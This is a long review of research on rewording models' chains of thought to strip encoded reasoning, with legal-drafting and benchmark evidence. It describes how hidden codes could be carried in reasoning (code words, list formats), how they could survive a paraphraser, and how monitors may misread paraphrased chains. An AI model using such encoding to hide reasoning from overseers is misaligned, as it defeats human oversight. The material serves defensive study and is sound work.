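Newer models still write polished clauses with missing exceptions, at least when they draft from scratch. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four small models write almost 9,000 contract clauses and scored each clause by its worst defect. About 23% were problematic or potentially unenforceable, and the rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.4 Nano to 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One clause capped the provider's liability without an exception for fraud. Three models graded the clauses, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite itself, and people reviewed only about a tenth of them. A paraphraser also has the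 advantage of starting from a text that contains the exception.

The simplification studies are good evidence of where legal rewriting fails, but weak evidence of how often a current safety paraphraser would fail. They probably overstate omissions, because asking a model to simplify encourages it to shorten, while asking it to keep everything does not. The average sentence in the insurance passages fell from 19 words to 14. The studies may also understate substitutions, because a simplifier can leave a clear "must" or a defined term alone, while a safety paraphraser is told to change the wording wherever it can. The models in both studies are also about two years old.

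### Automatic checks can miss a reversed duty

An operator who cannot pay lawyers to read every paraphrase might use an automatic score of similarity. Baral tested such scores on 373 sentences from Quebec statutes, each with one small edit that changed its legal force, such as "doit" (must) to "peut" (may), "before" to "after", or an amount multiplied by ten. The edited sentences shared 93% of their words with the originals on average. For each score m, Baral calculated

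margin = (m(s, s) − m(s, s′)) / (m(s, s) − m(s, u))

where s is the original sentence, s′ the edited one and u an unrelated one. A margin of 1 means that the score treats the edited sentence as if it were unrelated, and a margin of 0 means that it doesn't react to the edit.

| Checker | Margin |
|---|---|
| Seven scores that compare numerical representations of the texts | 0.022 to 0.039 |
| Language model grading with the law students' scale | 0.370 |
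| Entailment model, which judges whether each sentence follows from the other | 0.670 |

The edited sentences averaged 0.982 on BERTScore, a widely used similarity score, compared with 1 for an identical pair and 0.193 for an unrelated one. An operator who accepted everything above 0.95 would accept most of the sentences in which a duty had been reversed.

The language model deepseek-chat gave a score of 4.7 out of 10 when a duty became a choice but 8.0 when a choice became a duty, although the second change also matters to anyone newly bound by it. The grading scale was partly at fault because it takes off one point per error. With a minimal instruction that omitted the list of error types, the model's margin rose to 0.687.

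A metric can agree with human graders and still miss changes in legal meaning. On the insurance passages, the reduction in text length correlated more strongly with the students' ratings (0.64) than any similarity or entailment score did (0.48 at best), even though length can't show whether "must" has become "may".

Baral assumed that each edit changed the law and did not have lawyers confirm it. Baral also did not include a control set of harmless paraphrases, so the entailment model might reject many of those too. The model gave an average score of only 0.78 to a sentence paired with itself.

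Checking that the reworded contract is lawful would not be enough either, because ten days and thirty days can both be lawful when the parties agreed to only one of them. The labelling instructions in *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark of contracts with planted discrepancies, count a change as a contradiction only if it clearly breaks the law, and exclude edits that make the language more discretionary.

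### When the reading model changes its mind

Reader sensitivity matters in law too, because another model may read the paraphrased clause. Some of the instability in models' legal answers is unrelated to wording. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 500 questions from real cases. The models sometimes named a different winner when asked the identical question again, even at temperature 0, the setting that makes them as predictable as possible.

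In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 insurance disputes. They worded the question nine ways, including "is John covered—yes or no?" and "do you disagree that John is covered?". In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model gave both answers at least once.

That figure overstates the problem for ordinary paraphrasing. In three of the nine forms, "yes" means that the policy does not cover the loss, so a model that always outputs "yes" gives contradictory answers without interpreting any policy. Three of the models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes in the basic form. Most of the models were small or had little beyond basic training. GPT-4 did better, giving the same answer in all nine forms for only 5 disputes but a different answer in just one form for another 63.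 Even without the four most disruptive forms, models gave the same answer across the remaining forms only 33% of the time.

This experiment reworded the question but not the policy. Choi's experiment, summarised by Purushothama and colleagues, is closer to paraphrasing. It used 2,000 machine-generated paraphrases of each of five legal scenarios and found that various models were considerably sensitive to the wording. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) shows two legal cases in which paraphrasing a single fact reversed a model's classification, but two selected cases don't show how often this happens. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party could try different wordings until a model gave the answer that party wanted. An operator who can request new paraphrases could do the same.

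### Explaining a text and replacing it

There is strong evidence that plain English helps readers of legal documents. In experiments described by MIT News, nonlawyers could recall about 38% of a legal document and 45% to 50% of a plain-English version. Lawyers' recall rose from about 45% to more than 50%. The 105 American attorneys in the later experiment also preferred the plain version, according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*. These experiments did not test whether a model can rewrite a legal document in plain English without changing its legal meaning.

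If a paraphrase only explains a document and the original remains binding, a reader can use the paraphrase to understand the document and still check the exact terms before acting. But the paraphrase has to be right about anything the reader is likely to rely on. In 2024, a tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a passenger information about bereavement fares that contradicted the airline's actual policy.

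Replacing the operative text is far riskier. If a model drafts a contract and a paraphraser rewrites it before the parties sign, the paraphrase is the contract. Under the paraphrase of the invented clause, the Supplier "may" replace the unit. A court can correct a contract that fails to record what both sides agreed, but the Customer would have to prove what that was, and the best evidence might be a draft that the operator had discarded.

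Operative text can still be in plain English. A lawyer rewriting a contract can decide whether "and" should become "or" and ask the client when it is unclear, whereas an automatic paraphraser changes the wording without consulting the client. The people who sign may never see the original wording.

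## Rewriting a chain of thought before the model goes on

When a paraphraser rewrites a chain of thought partway through, the source model has to finish the problem from a reworded version of its own reasoning. If the paraphrase drops a condition, the model can make mistakes in the steps that follow. A language model also takes its style from the text it is continuing, so even a paraphrase that preserves the meaning can change how the model reasons from then on.

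Researchers can paraphrase a completed chain of thought and then ask for the answer, or they can paraphrase only the beginning and let the model write the rest. A completed chain usually states its answer near the end, so if the paraphraser keeps that line, the model can copy the answer and researchers learn little from the test. Paraphrasing only the beginning is a more demanding test and is closer to what an operator would do in deployment.

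### Short chains in 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the more demanding test on a 175-billion-parameter chat model. The model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and its chains of thought averaged four sentences. A paraphraser reworded the first one or more sentences of a chain, and the model continued from there. The paraphraser was not given the question, which made it less likely to steer the reasoning towards a correct answer.

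Accuracy stayed close to the original on almost all the tasks, no matter how much of the chain the paraphraser had reworded. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the benefit of writing out the reasoning was unlikely to come from information in its specific wording.

However, writing a chain changed accuracy by less than 5 points on seven of these eight tasks, so even a paraphrase that made the chain useless might have lowered accuracy by only a few points. On the three sets of school science questions, the chain changed the model's final answer less than 10% of the time. The one strong test was AQuA, a set of algebra problems, where the chain raised accuracy from 28% to 43% and changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

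A published sample shows what a paraphraser can miss when it doesn't know the question. The original chain compares light and sound, concludes that their only similarity is that both are waves, and picks option C. The paraphrase keeps the facts but omits the answer letter and ends by saying the two "differ in many fundamental ways". The question was evidently about a similarity, so the paraphrase emphasizes the wrong point, although the model could still find the answer in it.

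Lanham and colleagues also mentioned, but did not test, the possibility that a careful-sounding chain might help by prompting the model to imitate a careful reasoner, whatever the chain says. They left it aside because an earlier study had found evidence against it. But a four-sentence chain leaves little room for a model to doubt itself and backtrack. Reasoning models write much longer chains and often do this.

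### A score based on probabilities

Liu and colleagues apply their paraphrasability measure to completed chains. If a = −log p is the model's surprise at its original answer before paraphrasing and b = −log p′ is its surprise afterwards, the formula given earlier simplifies to

paraphrasability = (a − b) / (a + b)

The score therefore depends only on the ratio of the two surprises, so doubling the surprise always gives −0.33. This makes the score a poor guide to lost accuracy. An answer whose probability drops from 99.9% to 99% scores −0.82, while one whose probability drops from 50% to 30% scores only −0.27, although the second drop is far more likely to produce a wrong answer.

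Liu and colleagues tested the measure on three kinds of puzzle: making a string of 0s and 1s alternate with the fewest swaps, calculating dates, and finding the largest island in a grid. They chose puzzles that a small model solved less than 20% of the time without a chain and more than 90% of the time with one. This choice avoids the main weakness of the 2023 tests. They then trained versions of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a small open-weight reasoning model, on 5,000 examples of each puzzle.

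| Version | Chains it learned to write | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Correct reasoning in plain language | Near 0 |
| Encoded | The same reasoning, with numbers and key terms in code words | Negative |
| Internalised | Reasoning about a different puzzle, then the right answer | Near 0 |
| Post-hoc | Plain reasoning, after a prompt that already gives the answer | No prediction |

In the code for the grid puzzle, for example, "1" became "minnow" and "island" became "reef". GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the chains with instructions to keep their meaning and length.

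The measure distinguished the encoded version from the baseline on all three puzzles, because the encoded version's scores moved further from their starting point during training. This difference was clearest early in training and faded later, most visibly on the grid puzzle. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 2.0 Flash gave similar results.

Having another model reword the reasoning barely reduced the performance of a model trained to reason in code words. Across the paraphrasers and settings that Liu and colleagues compared, the encoded version's average scores ranged from −0.020 to −0.048. A score of −0.048 would lower an answer's probability from 90% to about 89%.

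One likely reason is that the prompt still contained the full codebook when the encoded version received the paraphrase. The paraphraser may also have left many code words unchanged, since it had to preserve the meaning and had no information that "minnow" stood for 1. If the chain had already stated the answer, the paraphrase probably did too. The experiment shows that the measure can detect a known code, but it provides no accuracy figure after paraphrasing.

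### Nine reasoning models and five cuts

Von Recum and colleagues did measure accuracy, on a much larger scale. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems that all nine had solved. They cut each model's chain after about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length, changed the text before the cut, and had the same model write eight continuations. Paraphrasing was one of seven changes they tried, and it accounted for more than 46,000 continuations per model.

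The paraphraser was Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model without built-in reasoning. It saw the problem as well as the chain, but it was instructed to preserve "every single piece of information" and the order of the steps. If the text before the cut already contained the final answer, the paraphraser had to stop before reaching it.

The study's main text describes the models as generally robust, and most of the results are in graphs. The appendix gives exact figures, whose standard deviations indicate that they are shares of individual continuations that reached the right answer. The mathematics results below are compared with those for a much smaller change, in which Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct wrote one correct next step at the cut and left the earlier text alone.

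| Model | Cut at 10%: added step | Cut at 10%: paraphrase | Cut at 90%: added step | Cut at 90%: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 91.9% | 91.3% | 94.1% | 91.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1% | 79.1% | 96.2% | 94.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 86.3% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3% | 77.9% | 99.2% | 96.2% |
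| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.8% | 83.2% | 99.6% | 97.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0% | 81.3% | 99.8% | 96.9% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 99.7% | 94.4% |

At the earliest cut, three models lost less than a point and the other six lost 6 to 19 points. As the cut moved later, the losses for those six shrank to 2 to 5 points.

Model size doesn't explain why some models lost more than others. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost almost 16 points at the earliest cut, while EXAONE-Deep and QwQ, which are the same size, lost almost nothing. Five of the six models with notable losses are distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Models that learned to reason by imitation may be more likely to follow the style they are given, but the experiment did not test this, and the models differ in many other ways.

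The pattern is the same for science, but the losses are larger. For logic, the table below uses a harsher comparison, in which the added step was deliberately wrong. It covers seven of the models at the earliest cut.

| Model | Science: correct step added | Science: paraphrase | Logic: wrong step added | Logic: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 98.3% | 97.3% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
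| QwQ-32B | 93.0% | 91.9% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 86.5% | 85.9% | 95.4% | 91.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 78.2% | 66.7% | 56.9% | 72.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 79.8% | 55.5% | 90.6% | 84.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 90.9% | 70.1% | 98.4% | 91.3% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 89.2% | 75.6% | 95.4% | 85.6% |

Rewording a correct beginning hurt performance more than adding a false step for five of these seven models, and also for the 7B and 32B versions of R1-Distill-Qwen. The smallest model was an exception. On logic, it scored 16 points higher with a paraphrase than after a wrong step, and 13 points higher than when the researchers scrambled one step with random characters. The paraphraser was about twenty times its size and could see the problem, so it may have improved weak reasoning while rewording it. An operator would welcome the higher score, but it would no longer measure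 what the source model could do alone.

### How a confident style could lower accuracy

Von Recum and colleagues attribute the losses to the paraphraser removing expressions of doubt. A classifier labelled 15.3% of sentences in unaltered chains as expressing doubt about the reasoning so far, compared with 6.8% in the paraphrased beginnings and 7.6% in the continuations that the source models then wrote.

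In one of their examples, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The source model's chain begins hesitantly, with "let me see" and a suggestion that there may be a simpler way than splitting the number into digits. The paraphrase keeps the facts of the problem but turns this tentative suggestion into a decision to use the whole number, N, "for simplicity".

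This might matter if the model then makes a mistake. The correct equation is 500 + N = 9N − 12, which gives N = 64. A model that gets the sign of the 12 wrong would solve 500 + N = 9N + 12 and get 61. If it checks this answer, it finds that 561 is 12 more than nine times 61, when it should be 12 less, and it goes back. A model that continues in the tone of a finished solution is more likely to report 61 without checking.

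Other kinds of interference tend to have the opposite effect. When the researchers inserted a false claim or a passage about the American Civil War, the models often began the next sentence with "Wait" and returned to the problem. Doubt rose sharply, then fell back to normal within about five sentences. A good paraphrase contains nothing to object to, so it changes the model's manner without raising doubt.

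In the last step of the explanation, less doubt leads to less reasoning. Seven of the nine models wrote shorter chains after a paraphrase, and von Recum and colleagues suggest that these models stopped too early.

### Does lost doubt explain the damage?

If shorter chains caused the errors, the models that shortened their chains most should have lost the most accuracy. In the table below, accuracy loss is the mathematics score after an added step minus the score after a paraphrase, averaged over the five cuts.

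| Model | Chain length after added step | Chain length after paraphrase | Average loss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | +8% | −44% | −0.2 points |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | +6% | −22% | 0.1 points |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | +404% | +331% | 1.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +14% | −37% | 4.3 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0% | −60% | 5.6 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +5% | −35% | 8.0 points |
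| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +1% | −62% | 9.1 points |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +5% | −61% | 9.4 points |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | +9% | +238% | 10.3 points |

The link between chain length and accuracy is weak. QwQ's chains shrank more than those of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but only the second model lost accuracy. Llama-Nemotron's chains more than tripled in length, and it lost more accuracy than any other model. It may have repeated itself or lost track of its reasoning, but it didn't fail by stopping early. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus also wrote far longer chains, but it did so after all seven changes, and paraphrasing lengthened them the least, so the growth is a reaction to interruption in general.

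The length figures are hard to interpret. Von Recum and colleagues report a reduction of about 60% for most models, but their table shows it for only three of the nine. They also removed the inserted text before comparing each new chain with the original. This text is a sentence or two when they add a step, but for a paraphrase it may be the whole rewritten beginning, which averages half of the original chain over the five cuts. If they removed all of that and compared the rest with the full original, a continuation of unchanged length would count as 50% shorter. In that case, the three models near −60% wrote about a fifth to a quarter less than before, but the four between −22% and −44% wrote more.

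The evidence for lost doubt has a similar weakness. On labelled sentences, the classifier caught 199 of 200 expressions of doubt, but it also flagged 24 of 200 ordinary sentences, or 12%. If its false-alarm rate was the same in unaltered chains, most of the 15.3% of sentences it flagged there were false alarms, and only about 4% of sentences expressed doubt. The false-alarm rate must have been lower in paraphrased text, where the classifier flagged only 6.8% of sentences. Paraphrasing clearly removed something the classifier responds to, but it is uncertain how much of that was doubt.

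A more direct test is to put some doubt back. On the logic problems, the researchers appended the single word "Wait" after the paraphrased text and counted the problems on which at least five of the eight continuations were right. Averaged over the nine models, the gains were:

| Cut | Gain from "Wait" after a paraphrase |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 points |
| 30% | 2.0 points |
| 50% | 1.5 points |
| 70% | 0.2 points |
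| 90% | 0.2 points |

At the earliest cut, "Wait" added only 0.6 points after a correct added step, so it helped more after paraphrased text. But the benefit isn't specific to paraphrasing, since "Wait" also added 3.2 points after irrelevant text and 20.5 after the start of an unrelated chain of thought. About 11% of the paraphrased logic continuations failed at the earliest cut, so a gain of 3 points would leave most of the failures, even allowing for the two figures being counted differently. One "Wait" can't replace all the hesitations that a paraphraser removed, so this is a weak test of what restoring them would do.

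#### More text changed, or a different style?

Paraphrasing rewrote everything before the cut, while the other six changes altered or added a single step. The greater damage from paraphrasing might therefore come from the amount of altered text rather than its style.

At the 90% cut, the paraphraser had rewritten nine times as much text as at the 10% cut, yet performance fell far less in the models that were affected. If altered text were harmful in itself, the late cuts should have lowered performance the most. The results fit better with a change of style being the cause, since that does the most harm when most of the reasoning is still to come. They would also arise if the model had nearly solved the problem by the late cut, leaving less room for error.

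The other result comes from a test in which one model continued another's chain from the 30% cut. R1-Distill-Llama-8B got a majority of its answers right on 94.0% of problems when it continued its own chains, and on 93.8% when it continued QwQ's. Unlike the paraphraser, QwQ is also a reasoning model. A beginning written by another model seems to do little harm if it is still written as reasoning, although QwQ's better reasoning could have made up for some loss.

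Errors in the paraphrases explain only a small part of the losses. GPT-5.1 compared 100 paraphrases from each subject with their originals and labelled 8% in logic, 7% in mathematics and 2% in science as not equivalent. Science had the fewest faulty paraphrases but some of the largest losses, including 24 points for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Even if every faulty paraphrase had led to a wrong answer, they would account for only 2 of those points. Errors could matter more in mathematics, where they might explain up to half of some losses. But EXAONE-Deep lost only 0.1 points in mathematics, so a capable model can apparently recover from most of them.

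Von Recum and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect altered chains from the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. The classifiers recognised paraphrased text with up to 99.6% accuracy, higher than for most other changes. The activations therefore clearly reflect the unfamiliar style, but a classifier can detect any consistent difference, including one that has no effect on the answer.

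The results suggest that the losses occur mainly because the model reading the chain is sensitive to its style. It is less clear whether expressions of doubt are the part of the style that matters. A paraphraser also removes informal language, false starts and small reasoning steps, any of which could help a model reason. To test the effect of doubt separately, researchers could paraphrase the same chains twice, with instructions to keep every hesitation in one version and remove them all in the other.

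### The missing baseline

All of these losses are relative to another altered chain. Von Recum and colleagues report 168,000 mathematics continuations per model, which is exactly 600 problems × 5 cuts × 7 changes × 8 continuations, so the total includes no continuations from the model's own unaltered text.

Assuming that the missing baseline is 100% would be wrong. The researchers chose problems that every model had solved, but a model that solves a problem nine times in ten will sometimes fail on the next attempt. On the science problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B was right 79.8% of the time when only one correct step had been added. With the paraphrase, its accuracy was 44.5 points below 100%, but 24.3 points below its accuracy with the added step.

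The added step is not a perfect baseline either, because it comes from a larger model and might help a weak one or prompt needless checking. For some models, the scores after several small changes are close enough to estimate the baseline. After four different one-step changes at the earliest mathematics cut, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored between 97.5% and 98.8%. Its score from unaltered text was probably in the same range, so its 83.2% after paraphrasing is a real and large drop.

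Every original chain led to a right answer, so the experiment could count the answers that paraphrasing made wrong but not those it might have corrected. In ordinary use, paraphrasing would correct some wrong answers, and the net loss of accuracy would be smaller. But the test problems were ones that a model with 1.5 billion parameters can solve, which makes them fairly easy for the larger models. On harder problems, where a model makes more mistakes and has to catch them, losing the habit of checking could reduce accuracy more.

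#### Tagged blocks and the cost of the procedure

Paraphrasing during generation usually means interrupting the model or making it mark off its thoughts, so that the paraphraser knows what to rewrite. This can lower performance before anything is reworded. Anthropic found a 7% drop on MATH after just asking a model to divide its thoughts into tagged blocks.

Suppose a model scores 90% when it reasons freely, 83% when it has to use blocks, and 81% when a paraphraser also rewrites each block. The rewording accounts for 2 of the 9 points lost, but comparing only the first and last scores would attribute all 9 to it. The other 7 come from the block format, and a less intrusive way of marking the text might recover some of them.

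A full experiment would therefore add one change at a time:

| Condition | What the difference from the row above measures |
|---|---|
| The model reasons freely | Starting point |
| The model uses the required blocks or pauses, and gets its own text back unchanged | Cost of the procedure |
| A paraphraser rewrites the text but keeps every doubt and false start | Cost of new wording |
| A paraphraser rewrites the text and removes them | Cost of a more confident style |

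The second row would also supply the baseline that the nine-model study lacks.

### From one rewrite to many

An operator worried about encoded reasoning would have to paraphrase repeatedly throughout the chain, because the source model could start a new code right after any single rewrite. Von Recum and colleagues paraphrased each chain only once before the model continued, so their figures do not show how the losses would add up over repeated rewrites.

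In their closest test to repeated paraphrasing, they inserted between one and five false steps into the reasoning on the logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning after each. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 95.0% with one false step to 88.1% with five, and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's fell from 63.4% to 45.6%. EXAONE-Deep's barely changed, from 99.8% to 99.1%. Repeated paraphrasing could do less harm, since it adds nothing false. It could also do more, because if the model started checking its work again as usual, the next rewrite would remove its doubts again.

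Much depends on whether the paraphraser rewrites only the newest step or the whole chain each time. For a chain of k equal steps, rewriting each step once means rewriting one chain's worth of text. Rewriting everything after each step means rewriting

1/k + 2/k + … + k/k = (k + 1)/2

chains' worth. With 20 steps, that is 10.5 times the length of the chain, and the source model has to wait for every rewrite and then read the new text. Errors accumulate too. If each pass corrupts a given step with a probability of 1%, the first step goes through 20 passes and has an 18% chance of corruption. Rewriting only the newest step keeps the chance at 1%, but it leaves each step's wording fixed once the paraphraser has dealt with it, so any hidden pattern that survives the first pass stays in the chain.

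## Training models on paraphrased reasoning

Much of the damage in the mid-chain experiments seems to occur because the source model has to continue from text in a style it would not have written. A student model fine-tuned on paraphrased chains learns to write in that style itself, so a lower score at test time can't come from unfamiliar text.

Paraphrasing can still remove hidden information in this setting, because the student can learn a link between wording and content only if the training text still contains that link. If the original chains carried useful hidden information, a student trained on them should outscore one trained on the paraphrases.

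Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses in the comparison. A student may learn some styles less well because they were rare in its pretraining data. The student also learns good visible reasoning that the source model may have discovered with the help of encoded reasoning, so it could outperform a model that had never used encoded reasoning. A high score shows that a student can reach that level without encoded reasoning, but the source model might still have used it.

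### Ten thousand chains from Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic ran the experiment in these steps:

1. The researchers took 10,000 chains that had led to correct answers on maths problems. An early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from 2025, had written them.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased each chain as a whole. Its instructions set rules for standard phrasing and asked for ordinary English and common mathematical notation.
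3. If a paraphrase was at least 25% shorter or longer than its original, the researchers dropped both. This removed about 10% of the pairs.
4. They fine-tuned one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The base model is the version from before the model learned to reason by reinforcement learning.
5. They measured pass@1 on MATH, with 1,500 samples.

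The two students' scores were very close. The length filter keeps the comparison fair because it removed the same problems for both students, but it probably also removed some of the worst paraphrases, such as those that left out a long calculation. A developer who skipped the filter might see a larger drop in score.

The other versions of the experiment help explain the main result. The four weaker base models are known only by size, from S to XL.

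| Training text | Student | Result on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Chains paraphrased in separate chunks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet base | Slightly worse than whole-chain paraphrases |
| Whole chains, original or paraphrased | Four weaker base models | Much lower scores, but little difference between the two texts |
| Chains with 5% of words deleted at random | Model L | Slightly lower |
| Chains with 20% of words deleted | Model L | Much lower |
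| No chain, only the answer | Model L and Claude 3.7 Sonnet base | Poor |
| Counting from 1 to 3,000, then the answer | Model L | Poor, and no better than no chain |

The last two rows show that the students needed their reasoning. A chain raised pass@1 by more than 50 points, and the counting test suggests that the benefit did not come merely from processing more text before answering.

Deleting words damages both fragile codes and ordinary sentences. If the original chains had contained an important code that the paraphrases lacked, deletion should have hurt the student trained on the originals more than the student trained on the paraphrases. There was no significant difference, which is mild evidence against such a code. Anthropic regards the test as ambiguous because base models have trouble learning from badly degraded text.

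The lower score for chunked paraphrases is harder to interpret. Paraphrasing in chunks tends to produce a less consistent style than paraphrasing a whole chain at once, so it breaks more patterns, and the score might have dropped because encoded reasoning was lost. But a less consistent style is also harder to learn, and the researchers did not apply the length filter to the chunked paraphrases, so more faulty ones remained. They add that the chunked version would look slightly worse still in a matched comparison.

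The result also covers only reasoning produced under a fairly generous length limit, which gave the source model little need to compress it. Schulz identifies pressure to shorten reasoning as one possible cause of encoded reasoning, and the study's author agreed in the Alignment Forum discussion that a smaller limit would be worth testing. A commenter there suggested that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might recognise a code used by its successor and preserve it when paraphrasing. The author thought this very unlikely but wanted to see other paraphrasers tried. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku had been hard to use because it rarely agreed to paraphrase long texts.

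### A false alarm in the cosecant problem

The chain in which a plan to check became "This is wrong" is a solution to the problem "Find csc 330°". The cosecant is 1 divided by the sine. The source model correctly works out that 330° is 30° short of a full circle, so sin 330° = −sin 30° = −½, and csc 330° = −2. It then checks this answer twice and decides to start again. The two paraphrased versions treat the checks and the decision to start again differently.

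| Moment | Original | Whole-chain paraphrase | Chunked paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | "Actually, let me double-check this." | "Let's verify this result." | "Let's verify this result." |
| Second check | "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." | "This is wrong. Let's double-check this computation." | "Let's double-check this computation." |
| Restart | "I think I made an error" | "This is wrong." | "This is wrong." |

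At the restart, both versions also turn a suspicion into a verdict, although −2 was right all along.

The same sentence appears in the paraphrase of a geometry problem, where the source model had written only that it was making things too complicated. The chunked version of that problem contains "This doesn't help with X", with a literal X, as if the paraphraser had copied a template. The paraphraser seems to have reduced many different changes of mind to a few stock sentences. This helps remove codes, because a model could store information in its choice between "hang on" and "actually", but it also erases the difference between looking for an error and finding one.

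The student trained on whole-chain paraphrases learned this habit. On the same problem, it correctly wrote that cos 330° is √3/2 and sin 330° is −½, which was enough to get the answer, since 1 divided by −½ is −2. It then wrote "This is wrong" and argued that the cosine has to be negative in the fourth quadrant, where it is positive.

Yet students trained on such text scored almost as well as those trained on the originals. One likely reason is that the student learns what a phrase means from what follows it. In the paraphrased chains, "This is wrong" often comes before a second calculation, so the student can learn to treat it as a cue to check again. The researchers had also selected chains that ended in a correct answer, so a mistaken "This is wrong" never led to a wrong final answer in the training text. Mid-chain paraphrasing, by contrast, tended to remove expressions of doubt, which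 can prompt the model to check its work.

The error matters more to an overseer, who may read "This is wrong" after a correct result and think the model has found a mistake. A monitor that counts admitted mistakes would count too many.

### From a gap of 1.4 points to a bound of 7

The comparison means little if the paraphraser leaves a code in the text intact. Suppose each of the source model's lists carries one bit, where a numbered list means an equation comes next and a bulleted list means none does. Four paraphrasers could treat these lists as follows.

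| What the paraphraser does | Does the code survive? |
|---|---|
| Swaps every numbered list for a bulleted one and the reverse | Yes, with the two signs exchanged |
| Makes every list bulleted | No |
| Chooses a list type at random each time | No |
| Chooses at random for one list in five and keeps the rest | Mostly, because 90% of lists still have the original type |

Nobody knows exactly where a real paraphraser falls between these cases. The study judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least a fifth of the links, because the samples showed a good deal of standardisation and random sampling added variation.

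If encoded reasoning adds b points to the score and the paraphraser breaks a share s of it, the argument assumes that

gap = s × b, so b = gap / s

When s is at least 0.2, the upper limit on the contribution of encoded reasoning is at most five times the gap. The author put this limit at about 7 points of pass@1, which implies a gap of about 1.4 points, or 21 answers in 1,500. A chain of thought raised the score by more than 50 points, so encoded reasoning would account for less than 14% of that benefit. The author would worry about a gap of 5 points in a future model, because by the same calculation encoded reasoning could then account for up to 25 points, or about half the benefit.

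Multiplying the gap by five also multiplies its sampling error. If both students scored about 90% on separate samples of 1,500, the 95% interval around a gap of 1.4 points would run from about −0.7 to 3.5. Multiplied by five, the upper end would put the contribution of encoded reasoning at almost 18 points. Comparing the students on the same problems would narrow the interval.

#### Does a fifth of the damage cause a fifth of the loss?

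The formula assumes that the score falls in proportion to the damage. But if a code stores each item in three places, and a paraphraser destroys each copy independently with a probability of 20%, it destroys all three only 0.8% of the time, and the score hardly changes. A code that needs ten links in a row would fail 89% of the time at the same rate of damage, and the five-fold bound would then be much too loose.

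Training makes the first problem worse. In the last row of the list example, the student trains on data in which a pattern holds 90% of the time, and it could learn that pattern and use it in its own chains. The paraphraser would have randomised a fifth of the lists while barely lowering the student's score.

An experiment in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) lets us test the formula where the right answer is known. The researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems that require a set number of arithmetic operations. For some models, they scrambled the word order at the beginning of every training chain and left the rest intact. The accuracies below are for problems with 15 operations, the most in the training data. The last column divides the drop in accuracy by the share of text scrambled, which is the formula's estimate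 of the whole chain's value.

| Share of text scrambled | Accuracy | Loss | Estimated value of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | – | – |
| 21% | 98.5% | 0.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 29% | 74.9% | 23.9 points | 82 points |

A model trained with no chain scored 24.7%, so the chain's true value was about 74 points. The formula comes close to that value with 29% of the text scrambled, but gives less than a fiftieth of it with 21% scrambled, which is almost exactly the author's one-fifth. The models could presumably do the first few operations without writing them down legibly, so losing that part of the chain did no harm.

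This is an analogy, since Puduppully and colleagues scrambled visible reasoning in one place, while a paraphraser would disturb a hidden code throughout the chain. Their models were also tiny. But the experiment shows that a fifth of the damage can have almost no effect on performance. The study also mentioned that a small part of the visible reasoning might provide most of the benefit. The 7-point figure is therefore better treated as a rough estimate than a bound. The stronger evidence is that several student models, trained on two kinds of paraphrase, all scored close to those trained on the originals.

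### Reasoning from the wrong problem

If a student model can solve a problem without its chain of thought, paraphrasing the chain will not affect its score. Puduppully and colleagues tested an extreme case in which each training problem had the correct answer but reasoning from an unrelated problem. The models learned to write irrelevant chains, none of which passed a program that checks every step. The models still answered 81.7% of problems correctly across the range of difficulty they had trained on.

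| Operations needed | Correct reasoning in training | Reasoning from another problem | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 100% | 99.8–100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| 6 | 100% | 89.2% | 96.9% |
| 7 | 100% | 82.3% | 94.4% |
| 8 | 100% | 66.4% | 84.6% |
| 9 | 100% | 56.7% | 72.9% |
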